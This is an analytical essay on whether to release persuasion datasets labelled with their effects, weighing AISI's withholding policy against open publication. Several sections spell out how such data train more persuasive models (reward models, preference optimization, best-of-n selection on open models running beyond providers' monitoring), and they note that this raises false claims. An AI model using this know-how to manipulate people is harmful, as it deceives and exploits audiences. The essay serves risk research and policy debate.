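# Whether to publish persuasion datasets that could train more persuasive AI

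## What persuasion datasets contain and how they can train a model

A persuasion dataset is a collection of arguments or conversations in which a person or an AI model tries to change someone's mind. Researchers build these datasets to measure how persuasive AI has become. Many datasets include an outcome label for each text, which records its effect on the audience, such as a change in agreement or a donation. Other researchers need the texts and labels to check published findings, but a developer can use the same data to train a more persuasive model.

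How far that worry applies depends on what the datasets contain, which varies considerably, partly because researchers disagree about what persuasion is. *Must Read*, a survey of the field by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), quotes O'Keefe's working definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone who remains free to choose. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), counts an attempt as persuasion even when it fails. A dataset that follows this looser definition can contain only text, whereas O'Keefe's definition requires a record of the text's effect on someone.

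### Five datasets and what they record

On ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite strangers to change their mind. When a reply succeeds, the original poster answers it with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. For *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) gathered about 20,600 of these discussions, containing some 1.26 million posts and replies, from January 2013 to August 2015. Some opinions are much easier to change than others, so comparing successful and failed arguments across the whole forum would be misleading. They therefore matched each line of argument that won a delta with a failed one from the same discussion, choosing the one whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary. This gave 4,263 pairs, each labeled by which argument won the delta.

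The label is useful because it comes from the person whose mind changed, but it reflects much besides wording. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The people who post there have also already accepted that they may be wrong, which is not true of most audiences.

Researchers have more control when they collect persuasion data through an experiment. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues, together with its data. The team wrote 56 claims, one on each side of 28 topics such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, and chose topics on which few people have firm views. Human writers and five Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words. Each reader rated their support for a claim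 from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. The label is the second rating minus the first. Three people read each argument, and most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all.

Published counts of this dataset differ slightly. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) gives 3,939 samples, while *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, gives 3,882 arguments. Both figures probably count readings rather than distinct arguments. Three human writers per claim, plus five models with four prompts each, would produce 23 arguments per claim and 1,288 in all. Three readings of each would make 3,864, which is close to both figures. If so, each row records one person's response to one text, which is weak evidence of how persuasive the text is.

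*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) measures donations rather than opinions. The researchers paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. The dataset contains 1,017 dialogues of about ten turns each, labelled with the donation each person entered privately afterwards. Of the people being persuaded, 54% gave something. The donations were real money but small, averaging 35 cents and capped at the task payment. The researchers also had coders mark every sentence in 300 of the dialogues with the strategy behind it, such as an emotional appeal or a personal story, and had every participant fill in questionnaires on personality, morality and values before the conversation.

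Each of those encounters happened only once. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations each, 3,080 in total. Each participant talked with the same AI model every week about the same topic, which was either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much it had changed their opinion, and divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

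Talk2AI is less useful for training a persuasive model than its size suggests. Participants reported afterward how much their views had changed, but not in which direction. The researchers' opening instruction to the models was to point out fallacies in what the participant had written, not to argue for a position. However, the dataset links each conversation to a profile of the participant, including age, education, finances, personality and trust in AI, which is what someone trying to tailor persuasion to individuals would look for.

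Persuasive-Pairs records people's judgments of how persuasive a text's language is, but doesn't measure whether the text persuaded anyone. Pauli and colleagues took short texts from news, clickbait headlines, debates and chats, including some from Winning Arguments and Persuasion for Good, and had GPT-4 and two other models rewrite each one to sound more or less persuasive. Three raters compared the original with the rewrite in each of 2,697 pairs. They were instructed to judge the language, not whether it worked on them personally. Each rater chose the text with the more persuasive language and marked the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. This gives a score from -3 to 3, with no zero, so raters could not call a pair equal. The raters agreed fairly well.

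Anyone with an internet connection has been able to get all five collections, and the licences do little to change that. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), a study of persuasion in long conversations, and Pauli and colleagues both list Persuasion for Good under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. *ToMAP* (2025), a paper on training AI persuaders, lists the Anthropic data under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which allows non-commercial adaptation with credit if the result is shared on the same terms. It also lists a ChangeMyView collection under the permissive MIT licence, though this may be a different compilation from the one that Tan and colleagues released. The papers on Persuasive-Pairs and Talk2AI name no licence for their data and point readers to public pages on the hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub. None of the named licences forbids training a persuader. A non-commercial clause might deter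 a company, but it is unlikely to deter a covert influence operation.

### Why one label cannot stand in for another

The scores in Persuasive-Pairs measure perceived persuasiveness, a rater's opinion of how persuasive a text is. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) instead define persuasiveness as attitude change, the difference between a reader's position before and after reading. Perceived persuasiveness can be a poor estimate of attitude change, because the two can be associated with opposite styles of writing. In Persuasive-Pairs, the versions meant to sound more persuasive often use words like "truly", "must" and "shocking", while the toned-down versions often use "might" and "seems". On ChangeMyView, the replies that won deltas used calmer language than the ones that lost. They also contained more hedges, though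 this may be because they were longer.

Attitude change is also an imperfect measure, because people's ratings can drift for reasons unrelated to the text. Anthropic tested for this by having readers rate indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, before and after reading an argument against them, and the ratings barely changed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with British adults, uses a stronger safeguard. It compares the final opinions of people whom a model tried to persuade with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. This gives a sound estimate of the average effect of a model or prompting strategy. But training would use scores for individual conversations, and the comparison does not show how much of a person's shift came from their conversation.

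Some studies also measure whether people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that in one study, a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. However, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompting the model to supply information about the issue worked relatively well for changing attitudes but had no such advantage for changing behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in earlier work on charity appeals, where changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

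*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the AI's advantage over people in changing attitudes extended to real donations, where it was compared with professional canvassers. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a strong model can beat humans on both outcomes even if the prompts that suit one do not suit the other. In the donation study, the researchers had also instructed the model to use a strategy they had picked in advance for eliciting donations. A model trained on attitude labels may therefore get better at changing stated opinions without getting better at raising money or turning out voters. Persuasion for Good is small and old, but it is the only one of the five datasets with a label for real behaviour.

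Online engagement is the easiest signal to collect but the most loosely tied to persuasion. The LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources*, a catalogue of datasets in this area, includes PersuasionArena, which pairs similar tweets that the same account posted close together but that drew very different numbers of likes. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, its makers filtered 180 million promotional tweets down to 1.57 million such pairs, several hundred times as many as Winning Arguments has. Holding the account, timing and content roughly constant removes the most obvious distortions. Still, a like doesn't show that a tweet changed anyone's views or behaviour, since it may come from someone who already agreed or who enjoyed a joke.

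### One claim, two arguments, three uses

In an invented example, the claim is that public libraries should stay open until midnight. Argument A describes nurses and bus drivers who finish work after the libraries have closed, and gives an estimated cost for the extra hours. Argument B is that libraries are the pride of any civilized town. Three readers rate their agreement with the claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading A, and their ratings rise by 2, 1 and 1 points. Three other readers read B instead, and their ratings rise by 1, 0 and 0. The average attitude change is 1.33 points for A and 0.33 for B.

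The simplest way to use this material is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. A developer starts with a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and trains it further on the examples. Each one has a prompt, here the claim about libraries, and an answer to copy, here one of the arguments. Training adjusts the model to make each word of the argument more probable, given the claim and the words so far. After enough examples with different claims, the model tends to answer a new claim with an argument in the same style.

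This procedure doesn't use the ratings, so the model learns as much from argument B as from argument A. When Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Anthropic data, they kept only the claims and the arguments for this stage. Ratings can improve imitation if the developer uses them to filter the data. A developer who knows that B barely moved anyone can drop it and have the model copy only A. This filtering is optional, and someone without the ratings could do a rough version of it using their own judgment.

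Developers can use the ratings to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a claim and an argument and predicts a score for how persuasive the argument is. They commonly train such models on pairs of texts in which one did better. *Persuasion Index* distinguishes datasets that compare two texts from datasets that attach an outcome to a single text, but single-text outcomes are easy to convert into comparisons. Given two arguments for the same claim, a developer can label the one with the larger attitude change as the winner.

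The usual link between scores and wins is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of paired contests. If the reward model gives argument A the score a and argument B the score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The difference b − a is −0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. Only the gap between the scores matters. An untrained reward model might give both arguments the same score, which makes the probability 0.5. Training raises the recorded winner's score and lowers the loser's, so that the formula assigns a high probability to the recorded results. Because the reward model computes scores from the text, it must learn features that winning arguments share, and it can then score an argument that nobody has read yet.

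A reward model will learn whatever features predict winning, including unhelpful ones. In Winning Arguments, a rule based only on word count picks the successful opening reply about 60% of the time, so a model fitted to its reply pairs could do fairly well by preferring longer replies. Noise is also a problem. If the reader who moved two points for argument A had moved one point the other way, A and B would have tied.

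Pauli and colleagues have trained and published a model of this general type. It takes two texts and predicts the difference in their persuasive language, on the same scale from -3 to 3. Its predictions track the raters' judgements closely, with a rank correlation of 0.845, compared with 0.388 when using text length alone. Anyone can download the model and use it to rank texts without needing the original ratings. However, it scores how persuasive the language sounds, which is not the same as its effect on a reader.

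Developers can also use preference optimization, which doesn't need a separate scoring model. They train the writing model directly on triples of a claim, a winning argument and a losing one, making the winner more probable relative to the loser, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference. For this stage, Dalmiere and colleagues returned to the Anthropic data and used the ratings they had previously left out. They subtracted the first rating from the second in each row, then paired arguments for the same claim whose readers' ratings had changed by clearly different amounts. If each row is indeed a single reading, each pair compares one person's response with another's, so the difference between winner and loser partly reflects differences between the readers.

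A developer can select the best of several replies without further training the writing model. For example, the model drafts four replies arguing for late opening hours, the reward model scores them, and the persuadee sees only the one with the highest score. The benefit depends on how well the scores predict the true effect on people. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of four random drafts is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. If the scores also correlate at 0.3 with the true effect, the expected gain in persuasion is about 0.3 of a standard deviation of that effect, and with no correlation it is zero.

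Imitation needs only the text. Reward models and preference optimization also need the outcome label, or some other judgement of which text is better. Selection needs a reward model, so it depends on labels indirectly, though someone using a published reward model may never see them. A label without its text is useless for all of these purposes, because a score of 1.33 contains no information about how to write argument A.

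A developer who has only the texts might ask an AI model to supply the missing judgements. Anthropic tried this in 2024 and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with those of human readers. Labruna and colleagues gave five models the pairs from Winning Arguments and asked them to score each reply for persuasiveness. The models picked the real winner between 54% and 57% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and did better when first led through an analysis of rhetorical strategies. The strongest of them was OpenAI's o3, which is well behind today's models, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used forum discussions in which the original posters had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. They found that people and models agreed on the strongest cues but differed on subtler ones. New content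 and assertive language swayed people more, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and had tidy formatting. A reward model trained on such substitute labels would therefore learn some of what persuades people and some of what persuades a language model, without separating the two.

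## The case for withholding conversations labelled with their effects

The clearest case for withholding comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and has run some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Its policy bars researchers from sharing conversation transcripts with third parties. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the institute's 2026 study with the University of Oxford, gives two reasons: transcripts often contain personal data, and transcripts annotated with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a persuasion model. The researchers published the data and code needed to reproduce their results but withheld the conversations, apart from a few examples.

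The second reason was added recently. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* in 2025 and shares several authors with the 2026 study, also withheld its raw conversations. It cited only privacy, and told readers where to look for news about access. The experiment that the 2026 study cites as evidence of the training risk comes from this 2025 paper. Neither paper explains why the earlier statement omitted that risk.

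The difference matters in practice, because researchers can fix the privacy problem and leave the training risk almost untouched.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose an AI is trying to persuade a woman to support higher taxes for hospitals. She replies that her mother in Leeds waited fourteen months for a hip operation. The AI answers with figures on waiting lists and staffing, and her agreement rises from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale. A researcher could remove the city, disguise the operation and delete the study's records of her age and politics. The dataset would still contain the AI's argument, a vaguer version of her message and the 15-point gain, which is enough to train a reward model to predict the gain from the text.

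Personal details also seem to add little to persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested models that were given the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age, education and party. This information made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average across methods, and no method added more than one point. Knowing about the person during a conversation isn't quite the same as having personal details in training data, but the result suggests that a developer could train on anonymized conversations and lose little persuasiveness.

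Removing the outcome labels would make the transcripts much less useful for training a reward model, but they would still contain a participant's account of her mother's illness. The labels might also be easy to restore. Reproducing the 2026 analysis requires people's ratings before and after each conversation, so the published data presumably include them. If the institute released the text with matching conversation numbers, anyone could match the conversations to the ratings. Withholding the text would avoid both problems.

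### How much the labelled conversations added

The experiment behind the second reason began with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, tried to persuade British adults on political issues (the whole project covered 707). The researchers used these conversations to train a reward model, also a version of GPT-4o, to predict from a conversation so far how much the person's opinion would change. In a later round of conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted effect.

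The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. They tested the two methods, separately and together, on two versions of Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download and modify. One version has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the other has 405 billion.

Across the two Llama models, the reward model raised the average persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points from 7.3, an increase of about a third. Imitation added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and combining the two was barely better than the reward model alone.

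The failure of imitation supports the wording of AISI's policy, which singles out transcripts annotated with outcomes. The reward model was trained on the outcome of every conversation, whereas the fine-tuned models were trained only on successful ones and so had no examples of what to avoid. Some of those conversations may also have succeeded more because the participant was open-minded than because the argument was good.

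Thomas Costello, who led a 2024 study of AI conversations with believers in conspiracy theories, raised a similar doubt about both methods when a draft of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* appeared in July 2025. He asked its authors on a mailing list whether training had found messages that work on everyone or messages that appeal to people who change their minds easily. He also thought they had not measured opinions after every turn. The published methods describe ratings only before and after the whole conversation, so the data contain no direct record of which reply changed a participant's opinion.

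These doubts limit what can be learned from any single label, but the overall result still holds. The researchers assigned participants at random to models with and without the reward model, so the average gain is real even if it came mainly from people who were easy to persuade. A campaign would still benefit, though it would win over fewer firm opponents than the average suggests.

Human persuaders seem to benefit less than models from transcripts labelled with their effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 43 elite debaters studied their own transcripts, marked with the effect of each conversation, as part of eight hours of coaching. They did not become significantly more persuasive. The risk in releasing labelled transcripts therefore comes mainly from training models on them rather than from people reading them for tips.

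### Where the 51% comes from

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports in its abstract that training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Results vary widely between models. The table shows each model's average effect in percentage points, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
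| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
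| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The 51% is the gain for the smaller Llama model, since 3.04 is 51% of 5.93. That model started out weakest and improved the most of any in the table. The larger Llama model improved by 28%.

The smaller model's final score was 8.97 points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 8.55 in the same experiment, and the margins of error overlap. The smaller model also beat the larger Llama model when that one had no reward model, even though Meta had used about 50 times as much computation to train the larger one. AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, uses this result to argue that training on examples of successful persuasion matters more than a model's size.

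The main argument for withholding labelled conversations is that the people who gain most from their release may be those whom nobody can supervise. Many small open models can run on a laptop, beyond the reach of any company's rules, and labelled conversations might make such a model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The study warns that people with limited computing power could use these techniques to get around developers' safeguards, for example to promote radical ideologies or stir up unrest in a rival country.

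The experiment doesn't quite show that a laptop would be enough, because the small model wrote the replies but a version of GPT-4o chose among them. The researchers had trained that version through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could in principle refuse to serve a covert operation. To avoid commercial providers, the operation would also need an open reward model to choose the replies, and the study did not test whether one would work as well as the GPT-4o version.

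### The cost in accuracy

The reward model also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their factual claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, while the number of claims rose by about one per conversation. Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

The extra errors are probably a side effect of training for persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model that tries to include more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, a charity or political campaign that doesn't want to deceive anyone could still spread more false claims by training a persuasive model on released data.

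Audiences are unlikely to catch false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. However, the reward model reduced accuracy only slightly, and the effect was clear only in the Llama models. Among the commercial models in the 2025 study, the reward model had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

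### The small gain on frontier models

One objection is that the reward model did little to improve the most capable models available at the time. The commercial models in the table gained an average of 0.63 points from a base of 9.8, or about 6%, and the second experiment found no measurable gain. On this evidence, anyone who already has a good model would gain little from the transcripts.

Part of the explanation may lie in how the method works. A reward model that only chooses among drafts can't improve on the best draft, so it needs drafts that differ. The 2025 paper suggests that frontier models gave more consistent replies, which left less to choose between. The calculation for four drafts in the library example also works for 12. The highest-scoring draft is now about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the expected gain is

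gain = 1.63 × r × s

where r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and s is the standard deviation of the true effect among the drafts. If s is half as large, the gain is also half as large. Drawing more drafts is a poor substitute, since doubling the number to 24 raises 1.63 only to about 1.95.

The researchers call their result a likely lower bound. In each conversation the reward model chose among replies written under the same instructions, and they expect it to do better when the instructions vary between replies. A developer could also use the reward model's scores to train the persuading model itself, rather than to choose among its drafts. The study did not test this on any model, so the 0.63 points don't set a limit on what other uses of the data could achieve.

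The third experiment also gives some reason to expect larger gains. The average gain was 0.80 points, and the two most persuasive models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, gained the most. But GPT-4.5 gained almost nothing in the second experiment, which was smaller for the commercial models, so these figures don't establish a trend.

The main reply to the objection is that the danger comes from open models rather than frontier models. Companies such as OpenAI can monitor how customers use their models and close accounts, but nobody can do that for an open model running on someone's own computer. The open models in the study also gained almost four times as much as the frontier models. A release could therefore help an influence operation that OpenAI would have banned, even if it did nothing for OpenAI's customers.

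This reply relies on a comparison with a weak starting point. To compare models of different sizes fairly, the researchers took the raw Llama models, rather than the versions Meta had prepared for the public, and trained them all in the same way on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Companies usually put far more work into this stage, and it can affect persuasion a great deal. The study's first experiment included two versions of Qwen1.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers' version scored 6.26, and Alibaba's own chat version scored 8.68. The difference of 2.42 points is about as large as the average gain from the reward model on the Llama models, even though Alibaba's version was not trained on the researchers' persuasion data.

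A real influence operation would probably download the polished version, so its gain from the labelled conversations might be closer to the small one seen in commercial models than to 3.04 points. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model that OpenAI had prepared in the usual way, gained nothing, which supports this, although the margin of error is wide. The 2025 study did not apply the reward model to open models as their developers released them, and that experiment is needed to settle the question. Until someone runs it, the 51% is better evidence that labelled conversations can teach persuasion than of how much they would help a capable adversary.

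### A release cannot be recalled

Publication is also irreversible, which is a reason to withhold the transcripts whatever the exact size of the gain. An institute that withholds them can still publish them next year. Once they are published, people will make copies within days, and deleting the original would mostly inconvenience honest users. The same applies to a reward model trained on the transcripts, since it retains much of the information in the labels.

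Labelled conversations can also remain useful as models change. GPT-4o did all the persuading in the 56,283 conversations, but the reward model trained on them improved the Llama models too. In the third experiment it also improved GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released after the researchers had collected those conversations. A dataset that seems harmless with today's models and training methods could therefore become more useful to a persuader later, when it is too late to withdraw it.

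Suppose that publishing a dataset would bring other researchers one unit of benefit a year for ten years, but would also have a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If the only options are to publish now or never, publishing is better if the harm would be less than 100 units, because a 10% chance of losing 100 units cancels the ten units of benefit.

Now suppose the institute could wait a year and find out for certain whether the data are dangerous. Waiting offers a 90% chance of nine years' benefit, which is worth 8.1 units on average. Publishing now is worth ten units minus a tenth of the harm, which is less than 8.1 if the harm exceeds 19 units. Without the option to wait and learn, the harm would have to exceed 100 units to justify withholding the data.

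The numbers are invented, but they show that waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to find out how dangerous the data are. If nobody does, the institute gives up a year of benefit and faces the same decision again. The argument is therefore stronger for a delay accompanied by research than for a permanent ban. The 2026 data statement gives no date or test for reconsidering the policy.

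The case for withholding also depends on how much harm persuasion models could do, which remains uncertain. In its 2025 summary, AISI found little evidence that anyone was using them for large-scale malicious persuasion, though it warned that this could change. In 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cited reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations were using AI for two-way text conversations with the public. These reports show demand for such systems, but not that the conversations changed many minds.

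Outside an experiment, the hardest part may be getting people to talk to the AI. Participants in the 2025 study were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The authors doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI. Those who did might not be affected for long. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the 2025 study, and only about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months in the 2026 study. An operation would probably have to reach people repeatedly, and better training data would not solve that problem.

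### The argument over a public predictor

The question of what to hold back had come up in public before AISI's experiments. Lennart Finke, a statistics student at ETH Zurich, released *persuasion-prediction* (Finke, 2024), code for predicting persuasiveness with language models. Such a predictor does the same job as a reward model. The project used arguments and ratings that Anthropic had published, and Finke described it on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, in a post titled "Can We Predict Persuasiveness Better Than Anthropic?"

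The results were mixed, and one reader first thought Finke had gone about the research the wrong way. A day later the same reader was glad Finke had, reasoning that any help with understanding or measuring persuasion would contribute directly to a dangerous capability. The reader also doubted that the research was necessary for safety, since people would surely notice if AI became more persuasive.

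Finke admitted having been conflicted about this. Finke worried that agents of a totalitarian government might build tools around open models and send people private messages on Facebook. Without measurement, people might see such systems improve without knowing how or why. Finke also saw a defensive use, in which an email program would detect a manipulative message, warn the reader and offer to rephrase it. But Finke agreed that researchers should consider sharing any improvements on the published baseline only with safety organizations, and thought people at AISI would probably be interested.

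Another participant similarly argued that precise measurements of dangerous abilities are valuable but that many of the tests should stay private. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how much a better predictor would help a persuader, but AISI's experiment later supplied some. A predictor trained on tens of thousands of labelled conversations made two open models measurably more persuasive. This supports Finke's distinction between a real improvement and a weak baseline, which barely works and so gives a persuader little help.

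Finke's proposal applied only to future work. The baseline was already on GitHub under the permissive MIT licence, and Anthropic's ratings were also public.

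## The case for full publication

Anthropic released every claim, argument and score from its 2024 study so that others could "analyze, critique, and build on" the work. It called the ability to measure persuasion risks crucial for developing safeguards. Carrillo and colleagues published all 3,080 Talk2AI conversations so that researchers could look for signs of influence in the text, rather than rely only on participants' reports of how much their opinions had changed.

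AISI studies persuasion partly to show policymakers where the risks lie. If its findings will shape rules, people outside the institute should be able to check them. People who build defences against persuasive AI also need to study the same conversations in these datasets as people who build persuaders. If nobody publishes those conversations, only governments and large companies can learn from them.

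The two releases are weak precedents, though. Anthropic's models were at best about as persuasive as its human writers, and the Talk2AI models had instructions to point out fallacies. Neither team had to decide whether to publish tens of thousands of labelled conversations with a model that was trying to persuade.

### Checking two findings about facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that models persuaded people more when they made more checkable factual claims, and that changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. If both findings are true, a regulator might require companies to check the claims of any chatbot they tune to persuade. But if the second finding comes from faulty scoring, that rule would address a problem that doesn't exist.

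In one study, telling a model to give facts and evidence produced an average persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points, against 8.34 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets of instructions tested, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found the same pattern in 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, where the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. Because the limit also changed the messages' length and pace, it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

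The 2025 study rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was instructed to give facts and 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

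The researchers used AI models for all of these measurements. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, and a version with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Scores above 50 counted as accurate. To test the method, the researchers had two professional fact-checkers count and score the claims in 198 messages. The fact-checkers' averages correlated with the models' results at 0.87 for the counts and 0.84 for accuracy.

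Those correlations are high, but they cover only part of what the study concludes, because all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Instructing that model to give facts lowered its share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points. The drop was 16 points for the March 2025 version and about 28 for Grok-3, so the fact-checkers never saw messages from the models with the largest drops.

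The researchers sampled messages spread evenly from zero to ten claims, whereas the average message contained about 0.7. Such a wide range tends to raise the correlation. A high correlation can also hide a consistent error. If GPT-4o had found twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message, the correlation would still have been perfect.

An outsider can check some of this without reading the conversations, but other checks require their text. The 2025 researchers published their analysis code and aggregated data, and the 2026 researchers also published 24 example conversations and the measures they computed from the transcripts.

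| Question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| How persuasive was each model or instruction? | Ratings and experimental conditions |
| Did more claims go with more persuasion? | Ratings and existing claim counts |
| Did false claims persuade as well as true ones, if the scores are right? | Ratings, claim counts and accuracy scores |
| Did GPT-4o count the claims correctly? | The AI's messages |
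| Are the claims that it scored as false really false? | The text of the claims |
| Does something that nobody measured explain the effect? | The full conversations |

The automated checker's errors could produce the published gap in accuracy even if the model were equally truthful under all instructions. Suppose, as an invented example, that 82% of the March 2025 model's claims are true whatever its instructions. Suppose also that the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true general claims but 24% of true precise statistics, because it can't find their sources. If the instruction to give facts produces mostly precise statistics, the checker will rate 0.82 × 0.76, or 62%, of the claims as accurate. Under the other instructions, it will rate 0.82 × 0.95, or 78%, as accurate. These match the published figures.

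Nothing suggests that this happened, but someone with the text could check fairly cheaply. If people rated 200 claims from each condition, they could estimate a 16-point gap to within about 9 points either way. Rerunning the analysis with only the scores would just reproduce the 62% and 78%.

Social scientists have good reason to want this kind of check. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues used 18 AI models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the most capable models tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. A sample of 100 human labels was often better for avoiding false positives than 100,000 labels from a model. The team recommends that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try.

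Today's models are better, and Baumann and colleagues found that errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. A 16-point drop in accuracy is far from that threshold, so random labelling errors are unlikely to explain it. A systematic bias in the checker against one kind of claim could still explain the drop.

### Where the published numbers disagree

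The results of the two AISI studies also seem to conflict on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. In the third experiment of the 2025 study, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each extra inaccurate claim with about 0.01 points more. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Anthropic's results differ from both, since the most persuasive of its four prompts was the one that let models make things up.

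The differences may be real, because the studies used different models and topics. They may also come from how each team identified false claims. Anyone can read Anthropic's deceptive arguments and see whether the models invented facts or just wrote with more confidence. For the AISI studies, an outsider can reproduce both answers from the published numbers but can't find out why they differ.

Outsiders would also need the conversations to test new explanations. Earlier research had suggested that AI persuades through words of conviction, such as "completely" and "always". The 2026 team found in its transcripts that the AI used fewer such words than people did, and that adjusting for them did not reduce the AI's advantage. The team also lists three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one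 argument that a person cares about, or people might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. The team can't separate these explanations with its data, but an outsider might find a way to do so, perhaps by looking at which claims people mention in their replies.

Raw text can also expose problems that nobody thought to measure. The Talk2AI paper prints a sample record from a participant who had to write at least 50 words on their current view of climate change. The answer reads like an encyclopedia entry, with a definition and a bulleted list of causes, and the participant probably pasted it in. The same person rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion at 50 out of 100, which doesn't look odd on its own. AISI's 2026 study avoided this problem by disabling copy and paste.

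Those who favour withholding can reply that the main finding about claims doesn't depend on GPT-4o's counting. The 2025 researchers also asked participants whether they had learned a lot, and using those answers instead of the claim counts gave essentially the same results. This supports their reply, though people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say that they learned something. The 2026 study raises a similar doubt about its own ratings of persuaders in the donation experiment. Outsiders can also repeat the experiment with new participants, which is a better test of whether the pattern is general than rereading old transcripts.

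These replies are strong for claim density, which two large studies have linked to persuasion in different ways, but weaker for accuracy. Participants' ratings can't replace fact-checking, because people were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A new experiment could test whether persuasive models make more errors in general, but not whether the original scores were right. Publishing the text would therefore help most with checking the accuracy finding.

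### What open datasets have made possible

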